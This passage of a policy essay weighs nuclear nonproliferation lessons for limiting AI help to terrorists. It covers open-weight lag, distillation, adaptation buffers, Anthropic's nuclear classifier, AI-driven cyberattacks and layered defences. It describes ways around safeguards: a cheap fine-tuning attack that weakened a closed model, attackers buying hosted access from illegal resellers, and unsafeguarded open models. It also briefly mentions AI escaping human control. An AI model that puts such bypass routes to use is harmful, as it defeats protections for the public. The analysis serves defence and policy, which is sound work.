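| 2 | $2.8 million | 690 g |
| 3 | $460,000 | 120 g |
| 4 | $77,000 | 19 g |

After four years at that rate, the 18 grams of HEU that Georgia seized in 2010 would be almost enough for a bomb, and the roughly 20 kilograms in all the known seizures would be enough for hundreds. No system of guards and inventories could cope with that. The example assumes that the rate holds for four years and applies to dangerous skills as well as general ones, neither of which is certain. It also leaves out any fall in the price of compute, which would make the decline steeper.

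Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. The cost of running a model matters more for terrorism than the cost of training one, because a group that can download a capable model does not have to train its own. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI from a year or less before.

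Toner therefore separates two aims that people often confuse: controlling the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known virus. Export controls on chips are a realistic way to control the frontier, because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they are useless for controlling a fixed capability once it runs on eight chips in somebody's basement. Preventing terrorism mostly means controlling fixed capabilities, because a model that can help with an attack remains dangerous after a better one appears.

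### How long a lead lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long withholding weights delays the open release of similar capabilities. Using a broad index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated about three months.

The lag seems longer for cyberattack skills. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found four to seven months that summer, down from an earlier range of six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can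 prepare their models for a public test, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

All these estimates are under a year. In 1946 Acheson's committee judged that disclosing atomic information might save a rival up to a year out of five. Withholding the weights of today's best models seems to gain less time, and the open models that follow are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

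### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying its capabilities. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and uses them to train a smaller "student". The developer needs only hosted access to the teacher, not its weights. Nuclear material cannot be copied through remote access in this way.

In September 2026 a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they made millions of requests to the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development and greatly reduced their costs and development time. They also say DeepSeek's published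 training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have been referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

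AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, gives firmer evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had them translated, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The documents also show that Beijing encourages distillation in general, but they contain no instruction to companies to copy American models.

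According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced computing power. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

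This disagreement affects how much AI companies could achieve by policing their customers. Blocking distillation would noticeably lengthen the lead of closed models if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese developers would catch up almost as fast without distillation. Terrorists are unlikely to distil a frontier model themselves, but they could download a distilled model if its developer released the weights, and the original model's access rules would not apply to it.

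### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers already move them in large numbers and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. They add that AI has uses throughout the economy, so companies want to spread it widely, and that restrictions give competitors a reason to find substitutes.

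Horowitz and Kahn also observe that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Terrorists who stole half the plutonium needed for a bomb couldn't build one, but with a model six months behind the best, they would still get most of the help the best could give. Even a partial leak therefore does harm, and a control does some good if it only keeps attackers on weaker models.

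Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs, so for many others a downloaded model is the most practical way to have their own AI. If governments block these downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and unsupervised foreign providers. The evidence includes a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that ordinary users get around bans, but it is weak evidence about terrorists, who would avoid supervised services anyway.

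Gomes notes that hosted models are also vulnerable. In a 2024 experiment, researchers spent less than 20 cents to weaken a closed model's safeguards through a service that lets customers adapt the model. That is a serious flaw, but the company can screen such requests or withdraw the service, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips that run open models. Ansari says the most ambitious of these safeguards still need research. Computers people already own would also lack them.

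### What a temporary control is worth

Toner still sees value in restrictions that delay a dangerous capability by months or years, provided defenders use the time, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". AISI likewise says that while open models lag in cyber skills, defenders who can use the best closed systems have time to prepare.

Such a delay is possible because new capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, which still take enormous resources to develop. Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, and China has about 15 percent. Governments can find and supervise the few organisations working at this scale. A dangerous capability is easiest to control while only these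 organisations have it, and chip controls may help prolong that period, though not indefinitely.

The nuclear comparison can help with this choice without being exact. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many did not depend on a close similarity between the two. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others use failures as warnings, or cite the plans of 1946 as evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Hatz's review is a good defence of studying the analogy, but it does not answer Horowitz and Kahn, who object to copying nuclear institutions. A review of how researchers use a comparison can't show that the policies they draw from it would succeed.

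The Khan network's files and the *Progressive* case show that the time to decide about dangerous information is before anyone publishes it, which for AI means testing a model before its developer releases the weights. But in August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's new voluntary reviews covered the cyber risks of certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Extending the reviews to open models would close an obvious gap in the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 topped Epoch AI's ranking of open-weight models for cyber skills in October.

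## Combining AI access controls with downstream defences

If withholding an AI model gains less than a year, its value depends on what defenders do in that time. They can build downstream defences, which stop or limit harm after an attacker already has the knowledge or AI help. A guarded vault is one, and so is a repaired computer. A bomb-builder and a hacker might use the same AI model, but they need very different things besides it, so it makes sense to plan for one kind of misuse at a time:

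1. List what the attacker needs besides AI help.
2. Find out which of those things somebody already controls, and how well.
3. Estimate how long limits on access to the AI will hold.
4. Spend that time on the weakest later layer that defenders can improve before the time runs out.

| | Nuclear explosive | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed besides AI help | Weapons-usable material, skilled people, a place to work, transport | A target with an unrepaired weakness | Biological materials, equipment, laboratory skill |
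| Already controlled | The material | Nothing scarce | Some materials and some orders of synthetic DNA |
| How long access limits may hold | Probably under a year | Four to seven months | Probably under a year, and perhaps already over for known germs |
| Where to spend the time | The worst-protected sites that hold material | Repairs at poorly defended organisations | Screening of orders, disease detection, treatments |

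The time estimates are rough. They are based on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and someone who stole a closed model's weights could reduce that time to zero.

### What an adaptation buffer is worth

This period is Toner's adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

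Suppose 1,000 hospitals run software with a weakness that a new AI model can find. Limiting access to the model only postpones attacks if nobody repairs the software. If a government can help 100 hospitals a month repair it, and the limits hold for six months, 600 will have done so by the time attackers get a similar model. Two more months of delay or warning would protect another 200. Raising the pace to 150 a month instead would protect another 300.

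The scheme fails if new AI capabilities arrive faster than the repairs can be made. If a new capability appeared every four months and each required fresh work at all 1,000 hospitals, there would be only four months to do each ten-month round of work. Toner accepts that very fast progress could defeat this strategy, especially if several threats arrived at once. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, because adaptation may not work against AI systems that escape human control.

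### Nuclear weapons: material control behind the filter

AI might replace some of the skill that a nuclear plot needs, but it cannot supply HEU or plutonium. If an AI filter fails, the plotters still have to get past the people guarding the material.

Bunn's model gives a rough idea of how much the filter matters. In his example, a group with the material has a 40 percent chance of producing a bomb, and an attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of success overall. If AI made building the bomb certain, the overall chance would rise to 14 percent, two and a half times as high. But if building is much harder than Bunn thinks, and only 4 percent of groups with material would succeed, the same help would multiply the risk by 25. The filter therefore matters most if the sceptics are right that building a bomb is hard, whereas halving the chance of obtaining material halves the risk in every case.

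The best-documented filter is a classifier for nuclear questions, a program that sorts text into categories as a spam filter does. Anthropic built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose experts had been testing Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024 for potential misuse, such as developing weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the top-secret computing environment for this work.

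After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written it at a classification level that let it share the list. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and announced it on August 21, 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

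Neither side could show the other everything, because the agency had to protect classified information and the company its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 artificial test prompts from examples that the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

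In these tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that wrong flags are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80.

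Real users ask mostly harmless questions. Given a million harmless nuclear conversations and ten dangerous ones, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations would produce 10,000 wrong flags and nine or ten correct ones. Port officers have the same problem with radiation alarms, and a good second check is the remedy in both cases.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that events in the Middle East had prompted. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is more convincing than the artificial tests, but the testers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid.

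A larger limitation is that the classifier covers only one company's hosted models. Anthropic planned to share its approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) points out that no company can apply such a filter to an open-weight model that a group has downloaded.

The time that the filter gains should therefore be used to protect the sites that hold material. Pan and Cheng also warn that attackers could use AI against nuclear facilities' computers. Those defences could clearly be improved, since most countries with nuclear sites still don't require yearly cybersecurity assessments.

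### AI for hiding and finding nuclear programmes

AI could also make a weapons programme easier or harder for a government to hide. It might reduce the need for skilled staff and conspicuous factories, but it can help inspectors too. Pan and Cheng describe work at two American laboratories on a model that looks for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants. The IAEA is interested in using AI to review its surveillance footage.

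Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this contest. (David Allison is a political scientist at Yale, not the Graham Allison who forecast nuclear terrorism.) Their model gives one score to the technology for hiding a programme and another to the technology for detecting it, and tracks the difference:

**relative advantage = concealment score − detection score**

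Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the detectors begin ahead. Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower as it nears a limit of 120, because even a perfect adviser cannot remove the physical constraints on making material. Detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade their methods only after a crisis. A secret programme is more likely to escape notice the further concealment exceeds detection, but the chance of detection never falls below 10 percent. States make an average of one secret attempt every 20 years.

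Allison and Herzog compared two small detection upgrades, in years three and seven, with three large ones, in years one, three and six. The large upgrades also make detection more reliable. In a second version of the comparison, up to four times as many attempts occur once hiding becomes much easier. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Small upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Small upgrades, more attempts | Large, early upgrades, more attempts |
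|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | Almost 0 | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment in detection works very well if concealment improves slowly, but it hardly helps in the case where concealment improves fastest, unless it also discourages attempts. When concealment is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years sooner helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog expect more from export controls, limits on model weights and efforts to reduce governments' desire for the bomb than from early investment in detection.

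The model is intended to organise the problem, not to forecast outcomes. Its scores are judgements, and it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. Its most encouraging result also depends on the calculation stopping at ten years. Even with the large upgrades and the slowest growth, concealment overtakes detection about four months later under the formula, so the investment would have to continue.

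Other specialists are less worried. Allison and Herzog cite one such argument, that states may struggle to use new technology in their nuclear programmes, as they have before, but they reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it. That may be true, but running an enrichment plant requires much more than knowing how to use a chatbot.

The model is about states, but it matters for terrorism too, because the case for guarding existing stocks depends on terrorists being unable to make their own material. If AI ever let a small group run a hidden enrichment plant, guarding those stocks would secure only one of two sources of material.

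### Cyberattack: nothing scarce to guard

A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a weakness. None of these is scarce, so restricting materials can't provide a second barrier behind AI access controls, as it does for nuclear weapons. If AI lets ten times as many people attempt an attack, each attempt has to become ten times less likely to succeed to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

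Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software, originally developed to test defences, that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Some combine it with cheap open-weight models, and others buy access to hosted models from illegal resellers, so attackers are already getting around access controls in two ways.

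The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses the attackers exploited, but attacks are now faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers can find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the American agency CISA reached a similar conclusion. The NCSC believes good ordinary security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

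The weakest later layer is therefore basic maintenance, especially at organisations that have neglected it. In 2026 defenders had an adaptation buffer in which they could catch up on this work. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and at first released it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic concluded that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but a US government testing centre had also rated the model highly.

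The sequence fits Toner's idea. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen one. The limited release may have helped, but the timing alone cannot prove it because the attack software was spreading over the same months.

After finding 10,000 vulnerabilities, defenders still have to repair them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal, and defenders make their changes on live systems. A faulty repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each change and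 take responsibility for it. If Chismon is right, a buffer measured in months of AI progress gives defenders less time than it appears to, because defence still depends on slow human work.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October surge in serious vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October" and strained emergency responders. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing more software. But an organisation that cannot keep up with the repairs is worse off after a disclosure, because attackers can read it too.

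On December 1 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Connecting fewer systems is probably the better priority for a small organisation, because a system that attackers cannot reach needs less urgent attention each time a new model appears.

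### Weaknesses in cryptography

Repairs are harder when the weakness is in mathematics that much of the internet uses. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

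This is a clear case of using secrecy to gain time. The findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, so a replacement already exists. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop users from getting help with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

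The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same, and as they noted in their statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". If open models lag in cryptography by the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimates for cyber skills, one with similar abilities could appear by about the middle of 2027. The two companies would have finished by then, but a hospital or a small bank might not have started.

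The announcement also revealed to other researchers that there are weaknesses to look for, much as Hiroshima showed every later weapons programme that a bomb was possible. Staying silent would have kept that from them, but it would have given everyone else less reason to hurry.

Official warnings differed on how urgent the threat was. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is some months away, but a manager deciding whether to pay for new software this year needs a clearer answer. Newer cryptography also cannot protect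 messages that someone has already copied and may later be able to read.

### Biology: some inputs can be screened

A biological attack falls between the other two cases. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can check some of the purchases. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Screening is a weaker control than guarding plutonium. Germs reproduce and many exist in nature, so no inventory can show that none is missing. A buyer may look for the supplier with the weakest checks, as a thief looks for the worst-guarded site. Extending screening to the suppliers that don't yet do it therefore makes sense, as does investing in measures that help whatever the attacker used. Toner suggests disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many germs.

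In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. If open models have followed at the usual pace, it may now be over.

### What strict access controls cost

Governments could try to make access limits last longer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on this. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

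Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they had a physical bottleneck to work with that AI lacks. To keep an AI capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted models, and eventually research. A single advance that made training cheaper could make these restrictions ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

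They also draw on the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions would have done lasting damage if they had worked.

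Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. That record is encouraging about finding flaws, but Chismon's objection is about the next step, changing a live system without breaking it. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could shut down major websites.

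Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong against permanent controls but much weaker against a delay of a few months, which they accept could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. The drawback is that the costs then fall on hospitals, schools and power companies, which did not build the models. Resilience also needs many institutions to act together, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government is bad at.

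Pan and Cheng propose sharing the cost of defences through a global tax on AI that rises with a model's estimated contribution to the risk of nuclear, biological and similar attacks. Developers could offset the tax by paying for defences or building tools for inspectors. This would create the right incentives, but nobody can yet measure that contribution well, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies could refuse to collect the tax. Pan and Cheng also want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540 covers AI help for terrorists seeking such weapons. That would take little effort, though the resolution's committee cannot check whether countries comply.

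### Three nuclear lessons tested on AI

One lesson from nuclear security is to control a scarce input first. Guarding HEU and plutonium works against every nuclear plot, whoever plans it and whatever AI they use. AI itself may have no such input, since controlling chips cannot contain a given capability for long, but the lesson still applies if an attack needs a scarce input from outside the AI. For a nuclear attack that input is still the material, and for a biological attack it may be synthetic DNA. Cyberattacks have no comparable input, so for them the lesson offers only a warning not to wait for a bottleneck that may not exist.

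*Funding should go to investigators as well as sensors.* Most known seizures of weapons-usable material came from police work rather than border detection. AI companies' classifiers are like sensors, in that somebody still has to examine the accounts they flag. The FBI is also asking victims of cyberattacks to report them faster so that investigators can act while the evidence is fresh.

But nuclear smugglers were vulnerable mainly because they had to look for a buyer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not have to talk to anyone, and an automated attack may be over before the victim notices. Examining accounts can also mean reading private conversations, a problem that guarding a vault does not raise. These are good reasons to expect less from investigators against a lone hacker, but they matter less when attackers have to deal with strangers, as when they buy access from an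 illegal reseller or order biological materials. An undercover officer can pose as either kind of seller, though the Munich case suggests that a sting can create the crime it is meant to catch.

*Layers are likely to fail together.* An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run a classifier on the conversations and review suspicious accounts. If each layer misses 20 percent of attackers and they fail independently, fewer than 1 percent get through. But if 30 percent of attackers use an open-weight model instead, they avoid all three layers, and about 31 percent of all attackers get through. Adding a fourth layer at the same company would hardly change that figure.

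A corrupt guard might defeat two layers at a nuclear site, but no equivalent insider works for an AI company, a DNA supplier and a hospital. This is a good reason to put the next layer outside the AI company. The layers could still fail together, because one capable model could help an attacker at several stages, such as finding a supplier that does not screen its orders or breaking into the computers of one that does. Exercises that test the AI filter, the supplier and the police against the same imagined attacker would show more than separate tests of each.
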